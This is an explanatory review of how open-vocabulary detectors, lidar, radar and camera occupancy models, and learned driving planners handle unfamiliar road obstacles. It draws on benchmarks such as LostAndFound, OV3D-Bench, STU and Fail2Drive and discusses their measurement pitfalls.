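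DetPO improves the class descriptions given to a VLM without changing the VLM itself. It has the VLM describe each class, tests the description on the ten examples, and then has the VLM revise it to exclude the worst false detections and include the worst misses. On a wild boar dataset, Qwen3-VL originally labelled almost all juveniles and piglets "adult". With improved descriptions and a final yes-or-no check of each box, it labelled 63% of juveniles and 79% of piglets correctly. Gare and colleagues found that the original model's main weakness was confusing one class with another, and that better wording greatly reduced this confusion. The yes-or-no check reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed objects.

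Showing Qwen3-VL the example pictures directly lowered its mAP from 11.9% to 9.8%. The strongest models may be getting better at learning from examples. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether a model can work out a made-up visual concept from one picture that fits it and a few that don't. With extra information about the task in the prompt, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 65.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Without that information, Gemini scored 74.8%. The test only measures whether a model can tell if another picture fits the concept, not whether it could find the object in a street.

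Results from so few examples are also unstable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fits an artificial prompt to each of the same 20 datasets and reaches an mAP of 14.2% with a small Qwen3-VL model. Changing only the random starting point of training shifted scores by 20% to 28%.

Fine-tuning works better than prompting, but it can weaken the link between words and images. *RF-DETR* (2025) fine-tuned Grounding DINO on Roboflow100-VL twice, once with real class names and once with numbers. The results were nearly identical, so the fine-tuned detector got almost no benefit from the names' meaning. A developer who fine-tunes an open-vocabulary detector on cars and pedestrians should check whether it can still find a mattress when prompted for one.

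### Unusual obstacles in street scenes

Few of those datasets show roads. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested four open-vocabulary detectors on LostAndFound, the dataset of small obstacles on German roads. They used only the 179 images that had exactly one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels, roughly 55 by 55. They gave each detector five vague prompts, such as "object". For comparison, they also ran Faster R-CNN, which detects only a fixed list of 80 COCO classes.

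An obstacle counted as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.1 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every obstacle gets a higher confidence than every false detection.

| Detector and prompt | Obstacles found (of 179) | Boxes counted as false | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 154 | 1,888 | 0.65 |
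| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 162 | 2,033 | 0.36 |
| Grounding DINO, "obstacle on the street" | 118 | 1,562 | 0.07 |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 100 | 2,400 | 0.05 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 22 | 0 | 0.12 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 133 | 197 | 0.59 |
| YOLO-World, "obstacle on the street" | 9 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37 | 680 | 0.02 |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found four times as many obstacles as Faster R-CNN. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps a detector notice things that aren't on a fixed list. But Grounding DINO still missed 25 fairly large obstacles, or 14%, and the test left out the small, distant ones that a fast car most needs to detect.

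The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Changing "object" to "obstacle on the street" cut Grounding DINO's area under the curve from 0.65 to 0.07, although it still found 118 obstacles. Much of the drop came from its confidence scores, which no longer ranked real obstacles above other detections. Without that ranking, a developer can't set a threshold that keeps the obstacles and removes the rest. No single wording worked best for every detector. YOLO-World did far better with "object on the street" than with "object".

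The 1,888 false boxes average more than ten per image, but they aren't necessarily false alarms. Each image has only one labelled obstacle, so a correct box around a parked car or a lamp post counts as an error. Mütze and colleagues note that some obstacles in LostAndFound also have no label. They didn't count how many false boxes were on real objects, so nobody can calculate the actual false-alarm rate from these figures. Most of these boxes probably had low confidence, because otherwise the area under the curve could not have reached 0.65.

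### Where an object is and what it is

Mütze and colleagues then replaced the real obstacles with invented ones. They prompted an image generator with up to four random words from a dictionary database plus the word "hybrid", and inserted the resulting object into the street scene in place of the real obstacle. They discarded images in which no object appeared, which left 3,539. Almost none of these hybrids can have had a name or label in the pretraining data.

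Grounding DINO found 84% of the generated objects with the prompt "object", compared with 86% of the real obstacles. Its boxes fitted the generated objects less well, and AP averaged over stricter overlap thresholds fell from 55% to 20%. Faster R-CNN found 62% of the generated objects but only 21% of the real obstacles, so the generated objects don't perfectly imitate real ones.

Some scenes had more misses than others. Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the generated dataset, each with different objects in the same places, and counted the misses in each scene. The ranking of scenes by number of misses was nearly the same in all four versions, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. Correlations with the ranking for the real obstacles were lower, between 0.44 and 0.61.

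To separate the effect of an object's position from that of the scene's lighting or background, the team chose several scenes and painted 2,000 objects into each at random places on the road. Within the same scene, Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found nearly all of them in others. The misses still clustered when every object was a robot. The blind areas changed with the scene, the detector and the prompt, so a developer couldn't rely on a single map of them.

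Traces left by the image editing might also have made the generated objects easy to find. In a small check, Grounding DINO detected none of 21 places where the generator had removed an object and filled in the background, so editing alone didn't trigger it. But it detected 175 of 179 plain white ovals placed on the road. It apparently responds to almost anything that stands out as a separate shape, whatever it is. That helps with new kinds of object, but the model may still miss a familiar object, such as a mattress, in a blind area.

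### Boxes in the right place with the wrong name

*OV3D-Bench* (Gladkova, Peri and colleagues, August 2026) measures locating objects separately from naming them. It covers seven 3D object detectors, most of which use a single camera image, and seven datasets of rooms and roads. It scores locating as the share of labelled objects that overlap a predicted box with a 3D IoU of at least 0.15, whatever name the box has. It scores the whole task with mAP, which also requires the right name and penalises false boxes.

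| Detector | KITTI: objects located | KITTI: mAP | Argoverse 2: objects located | Argoverse 2: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVMono3D | 72.9% | 16.0% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| DetAny3D | 64.2% | 19.7% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| WildDet3D | 59.7% | 19.9% | 32.6% | 4.8% |
| Cube R-CNN with remapping | 71.6% | 17.6% | 28.6% | 11.1% |

KITTI and Argoverse 2 both contain road scenes, but KITTI has six classes and Argoverse 2 has 27, including closely related ones such as "regular vehicle" and "large vehicle".

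Gladkova and colleagues conclude that the detectors' main problem is naming objects. In one example, five detectors boxed the same ordinary vehicle accurately, but their labels included "truck", "truck cab" and "railed vehicle". Across all datasets, only 15% of the naming errors on well-placed boxes confused one broad group, such as vehicles, people or seating, with another. Labelling a car "large vehicle" would probably cause few problems for a planner, but labelling a barricade as a person, as the detectors did for 12% of matched barricades, would cause more.

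The table alone doesn't prove their conclusion, because recall is more lenient than mAP in ways unrelated to naming the object. It requires an IoU of only 0.15, so a correctly sized box for a car four metres long can be almost three metres too near or too far and still count. Recall also ignores false boxes, which lower mAP. On Argoverse 2, even the best detector located only a third of the objects.

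Researchers trained a detector, OVM3D-Det, on two different sets of indoor scenes and tested both versions on one of them, ARKitScenes. The version trained on other rooms located 27.3% of the objects, nearly as many as the 29.8% located by the version trained on ARKitScenes. But its mean average precision (mAP) was only 3.0%, compared with 16.6%. The detector found almost as many objects in unfamiliar rooms, but its labels and confidence scores were much worse.

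*RoboAug* (2026) provides similar evidence for robots. It uses Grounding DINO to propose boxes in pictures from a robot's viewpoint, then names each box by comparing it with labelled reference photographs instead of text. This method scored far higher than Grounding DINO, LLMDet and SAM 3 did with text prompts. The comparison is uneven because the reference photographs gave the method extra help. Still, the matching step can only name objects that Grounding DINO has already boxed, so Grounding DINO must have boxed many of the objects in the pictures.

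### Separating the two jobs

The fourth row of the table comes from an experiment in which Gladkova and colleagues kept the boxes fixed and changed only the names. They call it remapping, and it needs no training:

1. Cube R-CNN, a 3D detector with a fixed label list, draws its boxes.
2. The method projects each box onto the camera image and cuts out that part of the picture.
3. SigLIPv2, a model that compares images with text much as CLIP does, scores the cut-out against every class name in the dataset.
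4. The box takes the name with the highest similarity, or disappears if no similarity reaches a threshold.

With remapping, a detector trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists can label a tram, provided that it draws a box around the tram. Cube R-CNN hadn't trained on Argoverse 2, but with remapping its mAP there was more than double that of the best purpose-built open-vocabulary detector. Indoors, it trailed OVMono3D on all four datasets and DetAny3D on three. SigLIPv2 gives correct and incorrect boxes similar scores, so the method can't reliably discard the bad ones. Gladkova and colleagues present remapping as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend putting it in a vehicle.

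Remapping was also much less sensitive than WildDet3D to the wording of class names. The team tried 15 ways of phrasing each name on a fixed set of 500 images. On KITTI, WildDet3D's mAP was 18.6% with plain names such as "car", but only 5.4% with elaborate ones such as "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". WildDet3D builds on SAM 3 and uses the prompt while searching for objects, so an odd phrase can prevent it from producing a box. Remapping uses the text only after the boxes have been found. Elaborate wording lowers a box's similarity to all the class names but mostly preserves their ranking.

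### Telling the model which classes are present

Many published scores come from tests that give the detector information it wouldn't have on the road. In a common protocol, the tester looks up which classes appear in each image and prompts the detector with only those. If an image has no truck, "truck" isn't in the prompt, so the detector can't mistake a car for one. Researchers call this help a class oracle.

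Gladkova and colleagues scored two detectors with and without the oracle. On ScanNet-200, which has 196 indoor classes, the oracle raised DetAny3D's mAP from 2.9% to 5.5% and OVMono3D's from 2.4% to 5.3%. On KITTI, it left DetAny3D's score for cars almost unchanged but raised its score for trucks from 26.7% to 37.4%, because the detector had been labelling other vehicles as trucks. Robicheaux and colleagues found the same effect on ODinW-13. Qwen2.5-VL's published score was 43.1%, but it scored 30.9% when they prompted it with all the class names for every image.

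The effect is larger still in aerial images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) prompted Grounding DINO with 80 class names, and it correctly detected 218 of 86,558 objects. When the prompt named only the classes present, about three per image, it detected 2,650. Tsourveloudis blames confusion between the names for most of the failure, but the detector still missed 96% of the objects when given one correct name at a time, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. The 80 names may also exceed Grounding DINO's prompt limit.

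SAM 3 depends less on this kind of help, perhaps because it scores each phrase separately. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports that an oracle raised SAM 3's mAP on an aerial dataset from 16.8% to 19.2%. Without the oracle, SAM 3 was less than one point ahead of OWLv2, an older detector.

### How much depends on the held-out classes

Another common protocol divides a dataset's classes into "base" classes, whose labels the detector trains on, and "novel" classes, whose labels are withheld. Researchers use the score on the novel classes to measure generalisation to unseen categories, but as in the open-world benchmarks, the novel objects can still appear unlabelled in the training images.

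The score also depends on which classes the researchers choose. Gladkova and colleagues used DetAny3D's existing predictions on SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes, to calculate mAP for 5,000 random groups of ten classes. The average was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The score would range from zero on the ten hardest classes to 38.9% on the ten easiest. DetAny3D led OVMono3D by only 1.6 points on all the classes together, so a lucky choice of classes could easily affect the score more than the choice of detector.

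The team picked the classes for the two extremes after seeing the results, so nobody would reach either extreme by accident. Two detectors tested on the same ten classes can also still be compared. But a single figure for "unseen classes" means little without the list of classes, and figures from papers with different lists aren't comparable.

Scores on unseen categories therefore depend largely on which classes are chosen. That choice has much less effect on whether locating or naming generalises better, because the most useful experiments measure both on the same objects. OVM3D-Det kept most of its ability to locate objects in unfamiliar rooms, while its mAP fell sharply. AnomNOVIC, the tabletop system described earlier, found most of the objects it couldn't name. Grounding DINO detected invented hybrids almost as often as real obstacles.

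In these tests, the ability to locate objects generalised better than the ability to name them, but it failed on aerial images. On Argoverse 2, the models failed to locate most objects, even by a lenient standard. None of the tests measured how reliably a detector finds a small, distant obstacle at motorway speed.

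## Detecting obstacles by shape and position without naming them

A car can avoid a mattress without knowing what a mattress is, as long as its sensors detect something solid in part of the lane. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a perception model from the self-driving company Waabi that works this way. The model separates anything that would block the car's path, such as a child sitting in the street, from surfaces the car can drive over, such as a slope, without relying on a list of class names.

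This removes the risk of a wrong name, but the car still has to measure the object's shape from far enough away.

### How far ahead a car has to see

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that takes 1 second to react travels 30 metres before it starts braking. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, or 105 metres in total. If it first detects a mattress 50 metres away, it has only 20 metres left for braking and hits the mattress at about 92 km/h.

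Many self-driving cars measure shape with lidar, a laser scanner that times the reflections of its pulses and turns them into a cloud of 3D points. Its beams leave at fixed vertical angles. If the angle between neighbouring beams is 0.2 degrees, the gap between them at 100 metres is 100 × tan(0.2°) = 0.35 metres, so a mattress 20 cm thick can fit between two beams. The chance that a beam hits its front edge is roughly 20/35, or 57%. A hit produces only a single row of points, and a brick may return one point or none.

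Further scans help because the beams land in slightly different places as the car moves. But at ten scans per second, the car travels 3 metres between scans.

### Removing the ground and grouping what is left

The simplest class-free method deletes the ground points from a lidar scan and groups the rest into objects. Patchwork++, an established method for removing the ground, divides the area around the car into patches and fits a plane to the ground in each. Points well above the plane are treated as parts of obstacles. A clustering algorithm such as DBSCAN then groups nearby points, and each group becomes an obstacle with a position and a size.

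This method has trouble detecting low objects. Sykora and colleagues use a version that converts a point's height above the plane into a probability that it is an obstacle. With their settings, that probability is 10% at 10 cm, 49% at 20 cm and 88% at 30 cm. A lower threshold would detect more planks and strips of tyre, but it would also mistake more bumps in the road for obstacles. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) warns that ground removal is sensitive to such settings and misses many smaller objects.

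Grouping points into objects involves a similar compromise. Neighbouring points on a distant mattress may be 35 cm apart, but the gap between a nearby pedestrian and a parked car may be the same. A fixed grouping distance will either split the mattress or merge the pedestrian with the car.

### Stereo cameras and radar

A stereo system compares pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. The nearer an object is, the more it shifts between the two pictures, so its distance is

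Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 2,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a mattress 100 metres away shifts by 6 pixels. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 4 metres. The front edge of the mattress is about 4 pixels high, so the cameras do capture it, but it is hard to tell from that distance whether those pixels stand up from the road or lie flat on it. Stereo also needs visible texture to match the two pictures, and a plain mattress has little.

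Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and rain better than laser light does. It measures an object's distance and uses the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the returning waves, to measure how fast the object is moving towards or away from the sensor. But it produces a coarse picture. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* explains that radar can't distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. Manhole covers and road signs also reflect radio waves, so an echo from something stationary ahead doesn't necessarily mean there is an obstacle.

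### Learning which parts of space are filled

An occupancy model predicts whether each small volume of space is filled, without needing to identify what fills it. Some models divide space into cubes called voxels, while others predict occupancy at any chosen point.

Lidar can supply the training labels. If a pulse reflects off something 40 metres away, the space in between must be empty, and something solid must lie just behind the point of reflection. *UnO* (Agro, Sykora and colleagues, 2024) labels the path up to that point as free and the next 10 cm as filled. Nobody has to draw boxes around objects, so a mattress gets its labels the same way as a car.

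TriO extends this method to three types of sensor. Its inputs are the latest camera images and a short history of lidar and radar points. The lidar points include the strength of the reflection, and the radar points include the speed towards or away from the sensor. The model then makes three predictions for any point (x, y, z) at time t, which can be now or up to a few seconds ahead:

| Prediction | Source of the training label | Loss |
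|---|---|---|
| Probability that the point is filled | Lidar pulses from the same moment or later | Binary cross-entropy |
| Probability that it belongs to an obstacle, not the ground | Height above the ground in lidar, or shape in the camera image | Focal loss, which gives more weight to badly wrong predictions |
| Speed and direction of motion | Radar | Absolute error |

Binary cross-entropy is −log(o) for a filled point and −log(1 − o) for a free one, where o is the predicted probability that the point is filled. Suppose TriO predicts 0.6 for a point just inside the mattress and 0.2 for a point in the air in front of it. The losses are 0.51 and 0.22, and training adjusts the model to bring both closer to zero.

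For the obstacle labels, Sykora and colleagues also use Metric3Dv2, a model that estimates the distance and direction of the surface at each pixel of a camera image. Ground usually faces upwards and changes direction smoothly, unlike the edges of an object. When the lidar label is uncertain, as it is for a point about 20 cm above the ground, they use the camera label if it is more reliable. They call TriO unsupervised because its own training needs no human labels, though people helped prepare some of Metric3Dv2's training data.

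The motion loss is

|d · (f − v) − r|,

where f is the predicted motion, v is the sensor's own motion, d is the direction from the sensor to the object and r is the speed that the radar measures. If the car drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary mattress, r is −30. A prediction that the mattress is moving away at 2 m/s gives −28 and a loss of 2. A mattress sliding straight across the lane also gives −30, so this label provides no information about sideways motion.

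### Tests with unfamiliar objects on the road

Nekrasov and colleagues collected STU with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They recorded 70 drives past objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. In 68 of them, they placed the objects themselves on quiet roads and drove at up to 50 km/h. A scan contains around 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object. The labels reach 150 metres, but the scores cover only objects within 50 metres that return at least five points. By the braking calculation above, a car needs 50 metres to stop from about 69 km/h, so STU's scores don't measure whether a model detects objects early enough to stop at motorway speeds.

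Most methods tested on STU aren't class-free. Like anomaly segmentation for images, they score each point by how poorly it fits the known classes. The table gives results on the hidden test set, where an object counts as found if the predicted points overlap it with an IoU above 0.5:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original baseline, three models combined | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% |
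| LIDO | 15.0% | 34.3% | – |
| NDP | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% |

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which trains without any examples of anomalies. Part of its training increases the magnitude of the feature vector for every point from a known class, so that a point with a small magnitude looks unfamiliar.

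In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) train NDP with artificial anomalies. They raise part of a patch of road in a lidar scan into a random bump and train the model to flag it. On the validation set, training with real unlabelled objects alone, mostly things like bins and lamps, gave an average precision (AP) of 2.1%. Training with the bumps alone gave 67.1%, and a careful combination of the two gave 74.2%. A model can apparently learn a lot about road hazards from shapes that don't represent any particular object.

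At NDP's false positive rate of 3.3%, a scan of 100,000 points would produce about 3,300 false alarms, compared with a few dozen points on real obstacles. NDP also found only about a quarter of the objects in the test set, partly because an object counts as found only if its outline is fairly accurate, which is difficult with so few points.

Sykora and colleagues tested TriO on STU without training it on STU data. It found 71.3% of the obstacle points, with an AP of 81.6%. These results aren't comparable with NDP's score, because the test included only obstacle points from some drives and ground points from others, so parked cars and hedges couldn't cause false alarms. Sykora and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test data.

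The test is more useful for comparing detection by shape with detection by name. Before training TriO, Sykora and colleagues checked how many of the obstacle points each labeling method marked. Text-prompted methods marked at most 59.5%, even when the prompt named the actual objects, while shape-based labels marked 79.9%. The gap narrowed after training. A version of TriO trained on text-prompted labels from OWLv2 and SAM found 68.8% of the obstacle points, 2.5 percentage points less than the version trained on shape-based labels.

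Mosco and colleagues also made three datasets by inserting computer models of objects into real scans from 32-, 40- and 64-beam lidars. They adjusted the inserted points to match each scanner's beams and removed any that other objects would hide. LIDO's AP ranged from 4.0% to 10.6%, and the best score in their main comparison, which didn't include NDP, was 23.9%. Mosco and colleagues suggest that small, sparse objects of known classes are easy to mistake for anomalies in these scans.

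### Scores for "other" objects

Some occupancy models also classify what fills each voxel, with a catch-all class for objects that have no class of their own. In *Occ3D*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built two benchmarks for such models from existing driving datasets. The models predict the contents of voxels 40 cm wide, mostly from camera images alone, and the labels come from lidar scans combined over time.

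On the nuScenes dataset, Tian and colleagues' own model had an IoU of 8.1% for the catch-all class and averaged 28.5% over all classes. On the Waymo dataset, the figures were 6.3% and 18.7%. *ODG* (2025) raised the nuScenes average to 35.5%.

These scores probably understate how well the models notice unusual objects. If a model marks a rubbish bin's voxels as filled but labels them as a barrier, they count as wrong, although a car would still avoid the bin. Small errors in position also lower the score sharply. If an object is two voxels wide and the prediction is one voxel too far to the side, the IoU is only 1/3.

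In another way, the test is too easy, because the training data includes labels for the catch-all class. The test also covers only the first 40 metres ahead of the car, which is enough distance to stop from about 60 km/h. Its voxels are 40 cm high, so a 20 cm thick mattress lying flat is only half the height of one voxel.

### Where shape is not enough

Occupancy models also rely on familiar shapes. Lidar measures only the near side of an object, and UnO fills in the rest from what it has learned about similar ones. This works well for cars, but the model has little basis for completing an unfamiliar object. *ProOOD* (2026) argues that current methods model rare classes poorly and rely too much on geometric consistency to fill in hidden regions. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) proposes flagging voxels whose contents look unfamiliar.

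Models also perform worse in new surroundings. *FreeOcc* (2026) reports that learned indoor models scored close to zero when tested on a different set of rooms and labels. The score required correct names, so it doesn't show how much of the geometry was wrong. *OccAny* (2026), a model designed for unfamiliar roads and camera arrangements, still performs much worse than models trained with full labels on the same kind of data as the test. *OneOcc* (2025) describes similar difficulty for legged robots with rare combinations of layout, weather and time of day.

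Some things look solid but aren't dangerous. Smoke and spray can reflect laser pulses, and smoke was involved in a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox. A plastic bag has a real surface, but a car can usually drive over it. STU's obstacles include plastic bags and leaves, according to the list of names Sykora and colleagues used for their text prompts, so flagging them counts as correct. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor interviewed by Popular Science, gives the example of a light cooler that falls off a truck. If a self-driving car brakes hard for it, a driver following too closely may hit the car from behind.

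Other dangers barely stand out. A pothole 50 cm wide and 10 cm deep looks almost flat to a lidar 50 metres away and 1.8 metres above the road, because a beam that just clears the near edge drops less than 2 cm before it hits the far side. The beam can reach the bottom only from within a few metres. Floodwater is level like a road, and it can deflect the pulses so that none return. UnO gets no training labels from pulses that don't return. TriO is designed to detect objects above the road surface, so holes aren't part of its task.

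An object's shape is also of little use for predicting what it will do next. A deer standing still has much the same shape and speed as a deer statue, but the live deer may run into the lane. Sykora and colleagues describe predicting the movement of rare objects as an understudied problem. Even when a system measures an obstacle well, it may not respond safely, since some planners ignore obstacles that are clearly visible in lidar.

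### Cameras alone or several sensors

Developers disagree about which sensors a car needs. Tesla removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch" and a "fool's errand", as Popular Science reports. The usual argument for cameras is that people drive by sight, so a good enough model should be able to as well. *TriO*, a paper from Waabi, argues instead for combining sensors because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Lidar provides precise shape, radar provides speed and works in bad weather, and cameras provide fine detail. Waymo's robotaxis also combine all three.

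Some of Waabi's own results support using cameras. Labels based only on camera images covered 76.3% of STU's obstacle points, compared with 62.8% for Patchwork++, which uses only lidar. This may be because low objects can cover several rows of pixels but rise too little above the road for ground removal to distinguish them from it.

Cameras also caused many more false alarms. Sykora and colleagues trained TriO on each set of labels in turn. The last column follows from their F1 scores:

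| Labels used to train TriO | Obstacle points found | Flagged points that were on obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 59.9% | about 49% |
| Lidar only (Patchwork++) | 59.5% | about 87% |
| Camera and lidar combined | 71.3% | about 85% |

This is fairly good evidence that the two sensors complement each other on unfamiliar objects. All three versions of TriO still used lidar while running, so the results don't show how a camera-only car would perform. They also don't measure Tesla's system, which may estimate depth better from several cameras and consecutive frames than Metric3Dv2 does from a single image.

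Sykora and colleagues fine-tuned TriO on labelled vehicles and tested how well it detected vehicles in Waabi's private long-range dataset. Removing the radar input lowered its mAP beyond 200 metres from 42.6% to 34.5%, while removing the cameras lowered it only to 42.2%. The benefit of radar may not carry over to debris, because a foam mattress reflects radar far less well than a truck does.

Individual crashes also don't show whether self-driving cars need lidar. Popular Science describes a Tesla that hit a deer without braking while, according to its driver, the company's Full Self-Driving software was on. Mitra suggests that the grey deer may have been hard to see against the grey road. William Riggs, another academic quoted there, adds that the car had no precise measurement of the deer's distance, which lidar could have provided. But a Waymo car with lidar also killed a dog, in a collision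 that the company called unavoidable. Both academics think that cars could eventually drive themselves using only cameras, though they say such systems currently lack lidar's precision.

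## Whether driving systems act correctly on unfamiliar objects

Detection scores don't measure how a car responds to an object, so a car can score well and still drive into a mattress. They also count every miss equally, so missing a mattress on the hard shoulder lowers a detector's score as much as missing one in the car's own lane.

Most of them also don't measure how early an object is detected. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 mattresses, but only from 40 metres away, while detector B finds 80 from 120 metres. A has the higher recall, but a car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 105 metres to stop. With A it could not stop in time for any of the mattresses, while with B it could stop for 80.

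Testing whether a car acts correctly requires letting it drive. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, which the plan cannot change, and the tester compares the plan with what a human did or preferred. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next, so a small steering error can put the car in a position that its training never covered. Closed-loop tests with real obstacles are dangerous, so researchers mostly run them in simulators.

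### Fail2Drive: the same road with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly test models on the same kinds of scenario they were trained on, so a model can succeed from memory. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing in it, such as replacing a pedestrian with a deer. The difference between a model's scores on the two routes measures the effect of the change.

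Developers may not train on the new scenarios, but they may use models pretrained on web data, which may include similar objects.

The benchmark reports two scores. The success rate is the share of routes that a model completes correctly. The driving score starts from how much of the route the car completes and multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction, such as a collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean:

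harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

SimLingo, a model that uses one camera and can describe the scene in words, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the changed routes. The harmonic mean of the two is 2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / 126.7 = 62.2. On the ordinary routes the harmonic mean was 80.9, so the changes lowered it by 23.1%. A harmonic mean stays fairly close to the lower of its two inputs, and it is zero for a model that never succeeds, however far the car gets.

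| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Harmonic mean, ordinary | Harmonic mean, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
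| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Full simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes. Their success rates fell by about 15 percentage points on average, or 22.8% relative to each model's success rate on the ordinary routes. Relative drops make weak models look better because those models have fewer successes to lose. Orion's harmonic mean fell by only 7.7%, but the model had failed almost half of the ordinary routes.

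### Which changes caused the failures

The 17 new scenario classes fall into four categories. The last column shows the average change in harmonic mean across HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four learned models that drove reliably on the ordinary routes.

| What the car should do | Scenario classes | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in a way it rarely practised, such as waiting | Road fully blocked; wall across the road; pedestrians walking in the lane; pedestrian crossing beside a construction site | −53.6% |
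| Steer round something | Unfamiliar obstacles; altered construction sites; cars parked at odd angles | −33.6% |
| Slow down or stop | Animals crossing; pedestrians stepping out from behind unfamiliar objects; a car ahead braking without brake lights; an ordinary car ignoring right of way; partly covered stop signs | −7.2% |
| Carry on as normal | Construction beside the road; construction in the opposite lane; harmless objects near the path; crowds on the pavement; printed pictures of children or red lights | −4.4% |

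CARLA users can assemble unfamiliar obstacles from any objects in the simulator, and a mattress lying in the lane would count as one. On routes with these obstacles, HiP-AD scored 11.4, PlanT 2.0 11.7, SimLingo 11.9 and TransFuser++ 22.8. The same models scored roughly 56 to 68 on the ordinary obstacle routes, so they had trouble steering around obstacles even before unfamiliar ones were introduced. Some of the new obstacles were large and plainly visible to both camera and lidar. In one example, the lidar points clearly outline the obstacle, but TransFuser++ draws no box around it and doesn't avoid it.

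In another example, TransFuser++ correctly detects a vehicle blocking the whole road but plans to continue at full speed. It should stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears, but its training included only obstacles that a car could pass. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its score on fully blocked roads, the smallest loss of the four models.

The most extreme version of this scenario puts a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a street. All four models' scores fell from nearly 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path into the photographed street and identified a vehicle there. The photographs can't fully explain the failures, because one of the five test cases used a wall without a printed street, and a score of 0 means that no model passed that one either. TransFuser++ also failed even though it had lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed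 on it.

The models relied on different objects to handle construction sites. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to 0 without them, even though the large warning sign was still in the road.

Pedestrians walking along the lane also caused failures, even though "pedestrian" is a known class. SimLingo's score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had a collision in 87% of these runs. It often slowed down somewhat, but its written description mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Its training had included following slow vehicles but not people on foot.

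### Why PlanT 2.0 matters

PlanT 2.0's results suggest that driving models have problems beyond poor perception. The model has no camera or lidar. Instead, the simulator gives it a list of nearby objects, each with its true position, size, orientation and broad class. Its harmonic mean still fell by 25.0% on the changed routes, more than that of any other learned model, and ended up below TransFuser++'s. On fully blocked roads it fell by 69.5%. PlanT 2.0 also scored 0 on the walls, and the photographs on them can't explain this because the model receives no images.

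The likely cause is how such models learn. PlanT 2.0 trains by imitation, copying the paths of an expert driver, here a program with hand-written rules. The expert changes lanes because something solid is in the way, but in the training data static obstacles come only from construction sites, which always include cones. Training therefore rewards "change lanes when there are cones" as much as "change lanes when something blocks the lane".

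An earlier study by the same researchers supports this explanation. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved and deleted objects in the model's input to see how its planned path changed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane or off to the side, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked. When they deleted the cones and left the warning sign, it planned to drive straight on. In Fail2Drive, a single mailbox on the centre line triggered a full evasive manoeuvre, probably because it stood where a cone would normally stand.

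The model had also learned to treat being turned outwards as a sign that the other lane was clear. The expert starts to pull out only when that lane is free, so in the training data a car that has already turned outwards always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand while traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. A car that drives this way might begin to steer round a mattress and then fail to stop for an approaching lorry.

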